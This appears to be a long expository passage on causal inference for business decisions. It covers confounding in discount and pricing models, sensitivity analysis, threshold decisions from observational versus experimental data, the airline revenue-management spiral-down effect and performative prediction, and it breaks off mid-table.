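The other application sets the size of discounts for restaurant customers. The training data covered one month and included people who received no discount and others who received various amounts. Xu and colleagues do not say that DoorDash chose the amounts at random, and they say they used double machine learning because of the "non-random nature of treatment assignment". Hu and Xu (2025), in *Smarter promotions with causal machine learning*, add that such programmes had previously offered the same discount to everyone, or to everyone in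 a given market. If the amounts in the training data differed by market, any hidden difference between markets would be a confounder.

The discount a customer received could also differ from the one DoorDash assigned, because of caps and eligibility rules. A 20% discount with a $5 cap takes 20% off a $25 order but only 10% off a $50 order, so people who place large orders receive smaller percentages. Xu and colleagues trained on the discount people received, which is confounded with order size unless the recorded features account for it. If DoorDash had randomised the assigned discounts, it could have used them as an instrument, like the random price multipliers at the grocery chain.

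DoorDash tested both systems in randomised experiments. The table shows the increase in the order rate compared with customers who received no discount, and the cost as a percentage of the cost of the uniform offer.

| | Increase in order rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery and other deliveries, same offer to everyone | 2.43% | 100 |
| Grocery and other deliveries, targeted offer | 2.44% | 55 |
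| Restaurants, same amount for everyone | 2.21% | 100 |
| Restaurants, personal amount | 2.56% | 28 |

The experiments measured the results of the offers directly, so these savings hold even if the training data were confounded. However, neither experiment included a simpler targeting rule, such as excluding people who already order every week, so the results show that targeting beat a uniform offer but not how much of the saving came from double machine learning.

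### Measuring the remaining doubt

When a firm can't run an experiment, a sensitivity analysis can show how large a bias a hidden confounder of a given strength could cause. In the form that *Long Story Short* gives for a constant effect, the limit is

largest bias = √(R_Y × R_D/(1 − R_D)) × S.

R_D is the share of the variation in the action remaining after adjusting for the recorded variables that the hidden confounder explains. R_Y is the corresponding share for the outcome, after adjusting for the action as well. S is the standard deviation of the remaining outcome divided by that of the remaining action. The analyst can calculate S from the data but has to assume R_Y and R_D.

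The formula also shows how adding controls can make the estimate worse. A control that explains the action but not the outcome leaves less variation in the action, which makes S larger. In the basket-size example, the discount moved up and down by a point within each period for reasons unrelated to demand. If the analyst adjusted for those reasons, only the confounded difference between the periods would remain, and the estimate would rise from $1.23 per point to $1.40.

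Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, work through a case from the travel site Booking.com. The company wanted to know whether adding an extra, such as a taxi, to a hotel booking causes customers to make more bookings over the next six months. It could not make randomly chosen customers buy a taxi ride, and loyal customers may be more likely both to add extras and to return. The published figures come from simulated data to keep the company's results confidential, so the true effect is known.

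Double machine learning estimated that an extra led to 0.123 more bookings per customer (95% confidence interval 0.107 to 0.139), but the true effect was 0.070. The robustness value was 5.4%, meaning a hidden confounder would have to explain at least 5.4% of the remaining variation in either the outcome or the action to bring the estimate down to zero.

Bach and colleagues used recorded variables as a benchmark to judge whether such a confounder was plausible. They left out the customer's membership status, measured how much worse the two models predicted without it, and assumed that unrecorded loyalty was about as strong. This gave a range from 0.084 to 0.162, or 0.071 to 0.176 after allowing for random error, and the true value was just outside even the wider range. In the company's real data, a benchmark that combined all the recorded signs of loyalty gave a range that included negative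 effects. The analysts and business staff judged a confounder that strong to be implausible, so the conclusion that extras helped depended on their judgement.

In other cases the analysis shows that the data leave the size of an effect very uncertain. *Long Story Short* estimates an elasticity of about −0.7 for petrol from a 2001 survey of American households, after adjusting for 24 recorded characteristics. A hidden confounder that explained about 2% of the remaining variation in both price and consumption would make the data compatible with no response to price, and one that explained 2.6% would make them compatible with an elasticity of −1.5. The survey recorded income only in broad brackets, which explained 15% of the remaining variation in price and 7% in consumption. Income differences within the brackets could easily overturn the result.

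The basket-size example shows how a high robustness value can mislead. With $2 of random variation in weekly baskets, the false estimate of $1.23 has a robustness value of about 74%, which would reassure most analysts. Yet the change in shopping habits explains 86% of the variation in discounts and 24% of the remaining variation in baskets, enough to cause the whole error of $1.03. The 86% is so high because the retailer made only one large change to its discount, at the same time as habits changed. An ordinary recorded variable, such as the weather, would explain far less, so using one as a benchmark would greatly understate the risk.

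Outside information about the hidden factor can give a better limit on the bias. *Long Story Short* does this for American 401(k) workplace pensions, where eligibility appeared to raise people's savings by about $9,000. The likely hidden confounder was a difference between employers, many of which add money to their workers' accounts. The analysis used the usual size of those contributions to estimate the largest plausible bias at about $4,200, so the effect was probably still positive.

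The retailer could use market figures in the same way. If industry data showed that competitors' baskets had grown by $6 over the same period, the retailer could attribute only about $1 of its own $7 increase to the discount. That calculation assumes that its customers changed their habits as much as other shoppers did and that competitors kept their discounts the same. If competitors had deepened their discounts too, the $6 would include part of the effect of those discounts, and the $1 estimate would be too low.

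## Loan rates and shop prices: when a confounded model still decides well

Corrections such as double machine learning aim to estimate an effect accurately. A shop setting a price only needs one that earns close to the maximum profit, and a biased estimate sometimes leads to such a price. Bertsimas and Kallus (2023), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, examine how much profit a firm loses if it predicts sales from price, ignores confounding and charges the price with the highest predicted profit.

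In a constructed example, a hoodie costs a shop $19 and can sell for either $20 or $28. Two models of demand fit the same sales records exactly but disagree about the better price:

| | Average profit at $20 | Average profit at $28 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10/9 (about 1.11) | 1 | $20 |
| Second model | 16/15 (about 1.07) | 15/11 (about 1.36) | $28 |

The margin is $1 at $20 and $9 at $28, so the first model implies average sales of 1.11 at the lower price and 0.11 at the higher one. The second implies 1.07 and 0.15.

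Both models can fit the records because each week's record shows sales only at the price the shop charged that week. Suppose the shop charged each price half the time and sold 1.11 on average at $20 and 0.11 at $28. If its choice of price was unrelated to demand, the first model is right. But perhaps it charged $20 in its busier weeks. If those weeks would have averaged 0.19 at $28, and the quieter weeks 1.02 at $20, then the averages over all weeks are 1.07 at $20 and 0.15 at $28, as in the second model.

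In the coupon example, the records were not enough to determine the size of an effect. Here they are not enough to determine the best decision either, however many weeks of data the shop adds. The shop can still use them to limit how much profit it could lose. If these two models are the only possibilities, it gives up at most 10% of the profit it could have made by charging $28, but might give up 22% by charging $20.

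### How much a biased demand curve costs

Profit usually changes slowly near the best price, so a moderate error in the price reduces profit only a little. For example, a shop that buys a product for $10 might sell 100 a week at that price and 5 fewer for each dollar it adds. Its best price is then $20, where it sells 50 a week and makes a profit of $500.

Now suppose the shop has tended to cut its price in busy weeks. Its records average 50 sales at $20, but the fitted line predicts 10 fewer sales for each dollar added to the price, twice the true effect. The model predicts the highest profit at $17.50. At that price the shop actually sells 62.5 a week and makes $469, which is still only 6% less than the maximum.

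The direction of the bias matters a great deal. If the shop had raised its price in busy weeks, the fitted line might show only 2.5 fewer sales for each dollar added to the price. The shop would then charge $25 and make $375, a quarter less than it could. If the line showed only one fewer sale per dollar, the shop would charge $40 and sell nothing.

Bertsimas and Kallus prove general limits of this kind for demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises. They measure confounding as the largest gap at any price between recorded average sales and true demand, as a share of what the firm would sell at cost. If that share is 1%, the firm earns at least 95% of the best possible profit. At 5% it earns at least 75%, and at 10% at least 46%. Above about 17%, the firm is not guaranteed any profit.

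The guarantees are better when confounding inflates sales more at low prices than at high ones, as when a shop discounts in busy weeks. The firm then keeps at least 84% of the best profit at a share of 5%, and at least 71% at a share of 10%. If the fitted curve is also a straight line, the fraction of profit lost is at most (average recorded sales / sales when the price equals cost)², however strong the confounding is. For the $10 product, that is (50/100)², or a quarter.

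Estimates from the grocery chain's ordinary records overstated how strongly shoppers respond to price, which is the safer error according to these results. The discount rule in the Zalando simulation cut prices when demand was weak, which leads to the riskier error of understating that response.

All of this depends on demand being close to linear in price. If we assume only that demand falls as the price rises, Bertsimas and Kallus prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the best price is just above cost and hardly anyone buys at high prices, but confounding slightly inflates recorded sales across a very wide range of prices. At a very high price, the margin turns that small excess into a large apparent profit, so the firm picks a price at which it earns almost nothing.

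### Interest rates on loans

Bertsimas and Kallus designed a statistical test to find out whether predictive methods lose a detectable amount of profit in practice. It is for firms that have recorded their confounders. An analyst first estimates the profit at each price, adjusting for the recorded confounders, and then subtracts the estimated profit at the firm's chosen price from the highest estimated profit. The test compares this gap with the gap that chance alone would produce in a sample of that size. If the estimated gap is much larger, the chosen price is detectably worse than the best one.

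Given enough data, the test detects any real shortfall, but it can miss a bad price when there is little data. The test also requires the recorded traits to include every confounder, so the hoodie shop could not use it.

They applied the test to data on how lenders set interest rates. The rate is the price of a loan, and lenders often quote higher rates to riskier applicants. Those applicants may accept more readily because they have fewer other offers. If so, a model that leaves out applicants' risk will underestimate how many customers a higher rate drives away, which is again the riskier direction of error.

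Bertsimas and Kallus conclude that predictive methods can generally be powerful in practice, with some limitations. Their test could account only for recorded factors, so the study cannot measure the harm from any hidden confounder in the loan data.

### Decisions that depend on a threshold

Many decisions are simpler than setting a price, such as whether to send a customer an offer. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, argue that for these decisions the estimated effect only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold at which the action pays for itself. Suppose an offer has to add $5 to a customer's spending to be worth sending, and it really adds $9. A firm that estimates $15 will correctly send the offer, while a firm that estimates $4 will wrongly withhold it, even though its estimate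 is closer to the true effect.

Firms also tend to have far more ordinary records than experimental ones, so estimates from the ordinary records vary less by chance. Fernández-Loría and Provost combine the two considerations in one condition. If both estimates are roughly normally distributed and the experimental one is unbiased, the confounded model makes fewer costly mistakes when

(true effect − average confounded estimate)/(true effect − threshold) < 1 − √V,

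where V is the variance of the confounded estimate divided by the variance of the experimental one.

In the example, the true effect is $4 above the threshold. If the confounded estimate averages $7, which is $2 above the threshold, the left side is 2/4, or 0.5. The confounded model then leads to fewer wrong decisions if its variance is less than a quarter of the experiment's, which usually takes more than four times as much data. With standard errors of $4 for the experiment and $1 for the records, the experiment leads to the wrong decision 16% of the time and the records 2% of the time.

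If the confounded estimate averages $15, the left side is negative, and the records are a better basis for the decision than the experiment whenever they are at least as precise. The bias helps in this case because it moves the estimate further from the threshold. If the estimate averages $4, the left side is 1.25, and the experiment is the better basis at any sample size.

### Large confounded records against small experiments

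Fernández-Loría and Provost tested the argument on 7,700 simulated data sets from a 2016 competition in causal inference, to which they added hidden confounding of known size. They trained one model on 4,000 confounded records and another on an experiment with 250 to 4,000 people, then used each to decide whom to treat. The confounded model often did at least as well as the experimental one when the experiment was small and the bias moderate. When confounding cancelled out the average effect, the confounded model did badly, and with 4,000 records each, it matched the experimental model in only 1.2% of the data sets.

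An experiment also causes losses, because it assigns treatment at random instead of according to the best available model. When confounding inflated or shrank the average effect by half, a typical 4,000-person experiment made up for these losses only if the firm had about 120,000 further decisions to make. That figure excludes the data sets where the experiment brought no improvement and the few where it caused no loss.

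In their simulations, Fernández-Loría and Provost added the same amount to the outcome of every treated person in a data set. This shifts everyone's estimated effect equally, so it preserves the ranking from the most to the least responsive. Real confounding can be worse, because it can reverse the ranking. eBay's advertisements had almost no effect on its frequent buyers, but a confounded model could easily rank them first because they were the people most likely to buy anyway.

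Their advertising case has more realistic confounding. It uses a public data set from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown advertisements to a random 85% of nearly 14 million people. The advertisements raised the share who visited the advertiser's site by 1.03 percentage points. To imitate targeting at likely visitors, the researchers used the best predictor of visits to remove the lowest scorers from the group shown advertisements and the highest scorers from the other group. They then deleted the predictor from the data. A plain comparison of the two remaining groups gave an effect of 4.08 points.

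They trained one model on the 6.3 million confounded records that remained and another on data from a 50,000-person experiment. The model trained on the experiment estimated the average effect more accurately. But the confounded model was generally better for choosing whom to show the advertisement to, except when the advertiser wanted to reach only a small fraction of people.

The same records would mislead an advertiser deciding whether to advertise to everyone. Fernández-Loría and Provost consider an advertisement that costs 1 cent to show, where each extra visit is worth 49 cents, so it has to raise the chance of a visit by about 2 percentage points to cover its cost. The plain estimate of 4.08 points, worth 2 cents per advertisement, is above that threshold, but the true average of 1.03 points, worth half a cent, is below it.

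For firms with no experiment, the researchers propose checks on the records. One is whether people who were more likely to see the advertisement also have larger estimated effects and a higher predicted chance of visiting without it. The Criteo data passed, with one minor exception. If a firm's data fail this check, it has good reason to distrust the model's ranking. The ranking could still be wrong if the data pass, partly because the check uses effects estimated by the confounded model.

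### Acting, waiting and experimenting

These results cover yes-or-no decisions and do not apply directly to prices, which can be wrong by a little or a lot. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT*, derives a similar rule for price changes by a manufacturer that sells through independent shops and controls only its list price. The proposed system estimates elasticities with double machine learning and recommends a new price (ACT) only if the estimate passes every one of a series of checks. Otherwise it keeps the old price (WAIT), and it marks some of those products as candidates for a pricing experiment.

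The rule assumes that profit falls away from the best price as a quadratic curve. Let d be the distance from the current price to the best one, m the recommended move, and κ the steepness of the curve. The gain from making the move is

gain = (κ/2) × m × (2d − m).

If the best price is 4% above the current one, a rise of 6% overshoots but still increases profit. A rise of 8% leaves the price just as far from the best one, so profit stays the same, and a rise of 10% loses money. For a group of products, the corresponding measure is the calibration slope, the slope of a line fitted to the true distances to the best prices, plotted against the recommended moves. On average, following the recommendations earns more than holding prices exactly when this slope exceeds one half.

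An estimate can therefore be badly confounded and still worth acting on. In one set of simulations, some products' price changes were confounded with promotions. The median estimate of their elasticity was −0.103, and the true value was −1.190. A 10% price rise would have reduced sales by about 11%, but the estimate implied a reduction of 1%. The system's checks rejected these products every time. Yet acting on the estimates would have raised profit on average, because the best price in these simulations was almost always higher than the current one, and an elasticity close to zero also makes a price rise look profitable.

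Cadahia Delgado measured the cost of such caution in that market and in a second one with a different demand model. Needless abstention means waiting on a product when the data could identify its price effect. Profit losses are shortfalls from the profit at the best allowed price, as a percentage of the profit at the current price.

| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Needless abstention | 52% | 87% |
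| Profit lost by never changing a price | 17.1% | 6.4% |
| Profit lost by always following the estimate | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| Profit lost by the system | 15.0% | 5.6% |
| Harmful moves when always following the estimate | 9.9% | 35.7% |
| Harmful moves by the system | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Harmful moves when acting at random, as often as the system | 1.6% | 5.0% |

The system made far fewer harmful moves, but in the second market most of the reduction came from its rarely moving. Acting at random just as rarely would have been nearly as safe. Its rate of needless abstention was also well above the 20% limit Cadahia Delgado had set in advance.

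Waiting beats always acting only if the moves it prevents would have lost money on average. Those moves would have made money in both markets, but would have lost money in a variant of the first market with elasticities 2.6 times as large. In that variant, the system lost 8.7% of profit, while always acting lost 12.7%. A firm for which one bad price is very costly, perhaps because it would lose a major customer, might accept a lower average profit in return for fewer harmful moves. The simulations do not estimate how much avoiding those moves would be worth to such a firm.

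The one-half rule correctly predicted whether acting would pay in 37 of 38 groups of simulated products. Always predicting that it would pay would have been right in 30. This is limited support for the rule, because Cadahia Delgado derived it after running the simulations and wrote all the simulated markets. A real firm also cannot calculate the slope from its records, because it doesn't know the best price. It could learn the slope from pricing experiments, which is one reason the system flags candidates for such experiments.

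Real data gave little reason to trust the underlying estimates. In the Dominick's supermarket records, Cadahia Delgado used estimates from one period to forecast how sales would respond to 10,676 later price changes. The forecasts did worse than assuming sales would not respond. The retailer chose those price changes, so this is not an experimental test, and random error in the estimates could explain much of the failure.

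The checks also missed confounding that arises when the list price reacts to the previous week's demand. This reaction creates the price variation that the checks test for, so the system acted in 40% of these cases, about three times as often as it did for products whose effects the data could identify. Acting still helped on average for these products, whose calibration slope was 0.82, but the checks had not established that it would.

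### The threshold in the basket-size example

The promotion model has the same kind of yes-or-no decision to make, and its bias is on the harmful side. Each point of discount truly adds $0.20 to the average basket, the break-even point is $0.77, and the confounded estimate is $1.23. In Fernández-Loría and Provost's condition, the left side is

(0.20 − 1.23)/(0.20 − 0.77) ≈ 1.8.

A value above 1 means the confounded estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, and more records of the same kind cannot correct this. The one-half rule doesn't help either, because the retailer should lower its discount and the model recommends raising it. The calibration slope is therefore negative, and even a small move in the recommended direction loses money.

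The same bias would be harmless at a different threshold. A retailer that kept 15 cents of each extra dollar as margin, instead of 30, would need about $1.53 per point to break even. Both $0.20 and $1.23 are below that, so the retailer would correctly refuse the discount even if it relied on the false estimate. But it could not tell from its records that the bias had done no harm.

A very small experiment would help the original retailer more than years of records. If the retailer ran two weeks at 9 points and two at 11, in random order, the standard error of the estimate would be $1. That is too large to measure the effect precisely, but the estimate would fall on the correct side of $0.77 about 72% of the time. The confounded regression, using a year of records from before the change in habits and a year from after it, would almost never give an estimate on the correct side.

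## Airline seats: when retraining makes the error worse

In the basket-size example, retraining often left the false effect of discounts almost unchanged. When an airline retrains on its own ticket sales, the error can instead grow with each new estimate. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) sets out conditions under which this happens.

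An airline may sell seats on the same flight at a high fare and a low one. It holds some seats back for people who will pay the high fare, and it bases the number on past high-fare sales. But some customers who would pay the high fare if they had to will take the low one whenever it is open. If the airline opens more low-fare seats, fewer of these customers pay the high fare. The airline then underestimates high-fare demand, holds back fewer seats on the next flight and sells even fewer high-fare tickets.

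### Littlewood's rule

The number of seats the airline holds back is the protection level. When only that many seats remain, the airline closes the low fare. The standard way to choose the level is a rule that Littlewood published in 1972, which weighs a certain low-fare sale now against a possible high-fare sale later. The airline should protect an ℓ-th seat as long as

high fare × P(high-fare demand is at least ℓ) > low fare.

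With a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7, the airline should keep reserving seats for high-fare customers while the chance of selling the next seat at the high fare is above 70%.

In practice the airline repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of high-fare demand from past high-fare sales.
2. Use Littlewood's rule to set the protection level for the next flight.
3. Sell tickets, and close the low fare when only the protected seats remain.
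4. Add the flight's high-fare sales to the records and estimate again.

The rule assumes that each customer wants only one of the fares, whatever else is on sale. If customers are flexible, high-fare demand depends on when the low fare closes, so there is no fixed value for the airline to estimate.

### A flight with 100 seats

An earlier paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), simulates a flight with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. Three groups of customers arrive one after another, each averaging 50 people. The first group will buy only the low fare, the second will buy either fare, and the third will buy only the high fare. The airline wrongly believes that 75 low-fare customers arrive, followed by 75 high-fare customers.

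The best protection level is 95. If the low fare closes early, the flexible customers and the high-fare customers, 100 people on average, all pay the high fare. Protecting 100 seats would earn slightly more when demand is exactly average, but less over many flights, because weak demand would leave some seats empty. Under the airline's mistaken belief, Littlewood's rule gives a level of 70.

The table shows what happens when each group has exactly 50 people.

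| Seats protected | Low-fare sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 98.5 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 91 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 82 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

An airline that kept its mistaken model and always protected 70 seats would earn about 8% less than it could. The simulated airline instead updated the number of protected seats after each flight. In ten runs that started at 100, the number kept falling until it reached zero, the worst value. Revenue at average demand is then 70, 29% below the 98.5 at the best level, because the plane fills with low-fare passengers and has no seats left for the 50 people who would have bought only the high fare.

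### Why a low estimate confirms itself

In every row of the table, high-fare sales equal the number of protected seats. Early customers take all the low-fare seats, so the airline can sell high-fare tickets only for the seats it has held back. If it protects 40 seats, it sells 40 high-fare tickets, and a forecast of 40 looks correct even though about 100 people would have paid the high fare.

If the airline simply set the level to last week's sales, this cap would hold it steady. The level falls because Littlewood's rule, at these fares, calls for a level that high-fare demand exceeds on 70% of flights. Kleywegt and colleagues used stochastic approximation, which adjusts the level slightly after each flight. The usual version lowers the level when sales are at or below it and raises it otherwise, and these adjustments balance when sales exceed the level 70% of the time.

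Capped sales rarely exceed the protection level, so nearly every flight lowers it. The exceptions are flights with too few early customers to fill the low-fare seats, which leaves extra seats for high-fare customers. Even when no seats are protected, this happens on just under half of flights, which is too few to stop the level from falling.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect* uses theorems and simulations, so it does not show how often real airlines lose money this way. Kleywegt and colleagues report that some practitioners know of the effect. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes the same spiral in stock control, where a shop that runs out of a product records low demand and then orders less of it. It adds that an inventory manager would correct such forecasts by hand long before they became absurd.

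### Correcting for sold-out seats

A known remedy for the cap is to record demand as at least 50, rather than exactly 50, when an airline protects 50 seats and sells them all. Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, built this into the demand estimate and proved that the protection level then converges to the best one, provided that demand for the two fares is independent. Van Ryzin and McGill (2000), in *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, had proved a similar result for a method that skips the estimate, raising the level when the protected seats sell out and lowering it when they don't.

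That simpler method would also work for the 100-seat flight, even though some of its customers are flexible. When the level is well below 95, the protected seats sell out on almost every flight, so the method would raise the level until they sold out about 70% of the time, which happens at 95.

Correcting for sold-out seats cannot help when the plane has room for everyone. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) adapts an example from Cooper and colleagues in which a plane has 60 seats, the fares are 400 and 100, and exactly 50 passengers come for every flight. All of them are flexible, and the airline counts every customer.

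| Flights | Seats protected | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5 to 16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17 to 64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65 to 256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 to 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The airline begins with the best protection level and sells 50 high-fare tickets. It concludes that high-fare demand is 50 and protects that many seats, which opens ten seats at the low fare. Ten passengers buy them, so the airline records a high-fare demand of 40. At these fares, the level drops to the next figure once three-quarters of all the records are at or below it, so each stage ends after four times as many flights as the one before. Revenue eventually falls by 75%.

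The spiral can also go up. If 70 passengers came for the 60 seats and the airline recorded the people it turned away, measured high-fare demand would always be ten above the protection level. The level would rise until the airline sold every seat at the high fare.

### The airline's own decisions and hidden outside factors

In these examples, the same mix of customers comes for every flight, and high-fare sales fall only because the airline opens more low-fare seats. In the basket-size example, households changed their habits for reasons unrelated to discounts, and the retailer had no record of the change. The airline has a record of its protection levels, so it may be able to correct the error with data it already has.

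Both firms nevertheless misuse their estimates in the same way. They measure what happened under their past decisions and treat the result as a fact about customers that would hold under other decisions. The airline needs the distribution of high-fare sales given do(protection level = ℓ) for every level ℓ it might choose, but it estimates a single distribution from sales at the levels it has used.

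As with the retailer's discount, a large enough change in the decision would reveal the mistake. If the protection level on the 100-seat flight had fallen to 40 and the airline then protected 95 seats once, it would sell about 95 high-fare tickets instead of the 40 it expected.

### Modelling the choice among fares

Another remedy is to model how customers choose among the fares on offer. Talluri and van Ryzin (2001), in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, replace the separate demand for each fare with the probability that a customer buys it, given all the fares open at the time.

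In one example, an airline sells an unrestricted ticket for $800, a $500 ticket that customers must book 21 days ahead, and a $450 ticket that requires both early booking and a Saturday-night stay.

| Fares open | Buy at $800 | Buy at $500 | Buy at $450 | Average revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 only | 30% | – | – | $240 |
| $800 and $500 | 10% | 40% | – | $280 |
| $800 and $450 | 30% | – | 50% | $465 |
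| All three | 10% | 40% | 50% | $505 |

Opening the $500 fare cuts sales at $800 from 30% to 10%, because business travellers who can book early switch to it. The $450 fare takes no sales from the $800 fare, because none of the business travellers can stay over Saturday night. The airline should offer all three fares when it has plenty of seats, and close the $500 fare before the $450 fare as seats become scarce. A model with independent demand for each fare would always close the cheapest fare first.

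To fit a choice model, the airline has to know which fares were open at each moment, including moments when nobody bought. When there is no sale, it usually can't tell whether nobody visited or someone visited and left without buying. Talluri and van Ryzin start with a guess at the arrival rate and customers' preferences, then calculate the chance that each period without a sale had a visitor. They refit the model using those chances and repeat the process until the estimates settle. After 50 simulated days of bookings, their estimates of price sensitivity were −0.0014 and −0.0048 for two kinds of market, close to the true values of −0.0015 and −0.005.

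The simulated customers chose according to the same type of model that the researchers fitted, but real customers may not. Cao, Kleywegt and Wang point out in *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model* that the share of airline customers who book the cheapest open fare is often much greater than the standard choice model predicts. A rough correction may not be enough. Eijken simulated a version of the usual seat-protection rule that allows for customers moving up to a higher fare, and it reduced the spiral but did not end it.

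The set of open fares also has to vary. If an airline has only ever offered one fare at one price, different combinations of arrival rate and purchase rate can produce the same sales. When it sells a ticket in 20% of periods, customers might arrive in 40% of periods and buy half the time, or arrive in 25% of periods and buy 80% of the time.

Sales on the 60-seat flight are similarly ambiguous. With 50 seats protected, the first ten passengers buy the low fare and the other 40 buy the high one. The airline could interpret this as ten low-fare customers followed by 40 high-fare ones, as the standard model assumes. But on the first flight, when the low fare was closed throughout, the first ten passengers paid the high fare. Comparing the two flights shows that these customers are flexible, as long as both flights drew the same mix of people. If the airline had closed the low fare because it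 expected more business travellers, the mix of customers would be a confounder.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

The airline's forecast is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome it is about. Much of the research concerns whether repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. A stable model isn't necessarily useful. On the 100-seat flight, protecting no seats is stable but is the worst decision.

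Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. In a simple version,

average watch time = s + β × prediction,

where s depends on the video's quality and β is the strength of the feedback. Suppose s is 2 minutes and β is 0.5. If the platform starts with a prediction of zero, retraining changes it to 2 minutes, then 3, then 3.5, and so on towards s/(1 − β), or 4 minutes. The final prediction is correct, although half of the watch time comes from the platform's own promotion.

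The changes in prediction between successive models show how strong the feedback is. The prediction rose by 1 minute and then by 0.5, and dividing the second rise by the first gives β = 0.5. Subtracting β times the previous prediction, 0.5 × 2, from the prediction of 3 gives s = 2. But Hardt shows that this calculation can fail if quality or feedback changes over time. A hidden factor that made people watch more videos in general could look like feedback from the platform.

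When β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that penalizing large predictions heavily enough makes them converge to values proportional to s, however strong the feedback. If β is the same for every video, the platform can still rank them by quality. This works only if the data contain some trace of s. At average demand, the airline's recorded high-fare sales equal its protection level, which corresponds to s = 0 and β = 1. The data then contain no trace of the true demand, so retraining cannot recover it.

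### Retraining a warning system

A warning system has the opposite feedback, because a successful warning prevents the outcome it predicted. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) simulated such a system over three periods in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift*. Without the system, about half the cases ended badly. A model trained on those records then flagged the high-risk cases, staff acted on the warnings, and the share that ended badly fell to about one in 33.

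In the records from this second period, the people the model had flagged rarely came to harm. A model retrained on those records underestimated the risk to these people and no longer triggered the action that had kept them safe. Boeken and colleagues define the retraining effect as the change in the average outcome when a retrained model replaces the current one. They estimated it at +0.47, enough to return the share of bad outcomes to about half.

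The cause is that the retrained model predicts a patient's risk with the old system in use, while doctors need to know the risk without it. In a constructed example, one type of patient has a 60% risk if untreated and a 5% risk if treated. Doctors treat 20% of these patients when they have no risk score and 90% when they can see one.

risk without the score = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 60% = 49%

risk with the score = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

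Ordinary retraining would replace the useful figure of 49% with 10.5%. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the 60% and the 5% from current records, and then finding out how doctors would act without the score. A hospital could ask each doctor, before showing the score, which treatment they intend to give. Combining the figures gives the original 49%.

Like other forms of adjustment, the remedy fails if there is a hidden confounder. For example, if doctors treat the patients who look most ill, the untreated patients will be healthier than average, and the estimated 60% will be too low. The records must also contain both treated and untreated patients of each type. In the simulation, the system triggered action in every case above its threshold, so the corrected estimates for those cases are extrapolated from a curve fitted to lower-risk cases.

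Scotland has faced this problem with a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors have been able to see the third version of the score since 2012–13. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained the fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018. If doctors had prevented admissions among patients with high scores, the fourth version would underestimate those patients' risk.

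The new score was more accurate on test data. About 4,000 more people were admitted among the 50,000 it ranked highest than among the old score's top 50,000. But the test records also came from a period when doctors could see the old score, so they could not be used to measure how much that score had changed the outcomes. Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would slightly reduce accuracy but keep the new version from lowering anyone's score.

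Withholding the score from some patients would provide cleaner data. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines this option, in which developers retrain only on patients whose doctors did not see a score. However, those patients lose any benefit the score brings. Past randomised trials can also help developers evaluate a model, because their control groups show what happens without the treatment. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes using the treatment groups as well, by reweighting their records to approximate outcomes without treatment.

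Retraining is much safer when the predictions do not affect the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction from emergency triage* tested models on emergency-department data from 2018 to 2023, which included the pandemic. A model trained once on data from 2016 and 2017 averaged 0.875, and one retrained every six months averaged 0.893, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. This was a simulation, so no doctor acted on the predictions, and the new data reflected only changes in patients and hospitals.

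## A firm that learns from its own advertising and stays wrong

The airline's seat protection fell because its model assumed that each customer wanted only one fare. A firm can also keep a false effect when its model has the right form and it updates its estimates correctly. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show how this happens to a firm that chooses the size of its advertising campaigns and learns from the sales that follow. Sales are

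sales = α + βx + noise,

where x is the size of the campaign, α is baseline sales and β is what each unit of campaign adds. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. A campaign costs x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

The firm knows the form of this equation but not α or β. It starts with estimates a and b and revises them after each campaign by Bayes' rule, weighting the new sales data and its previous estimates by their precision. It then runs the campaign that maximizes its expected profit, a + bx − x²/2, which is always x = b.

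### A wrong belief that predicts sales correctly

Suppose the true baseline α and slope β are both 10. The best campaign is x = 10, which brings in sales of 110 at a cost of 50, for a profit of 60. A firm that believes the baseline is 34 and the slope is 6 will choose x = 6. It expects sales of 34 + 6 × 6 = 70, and actual sales average 10 + 10 × 6 = 70. Its profit is 52, and since its forecasts are right apart from noise, it has no reason to suspect that it could earn 8 more.

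Many other wrong beliefs also produce correct forecasts:

| Believed baseline | Believed slope | Campaign | Sales, expected and actual | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
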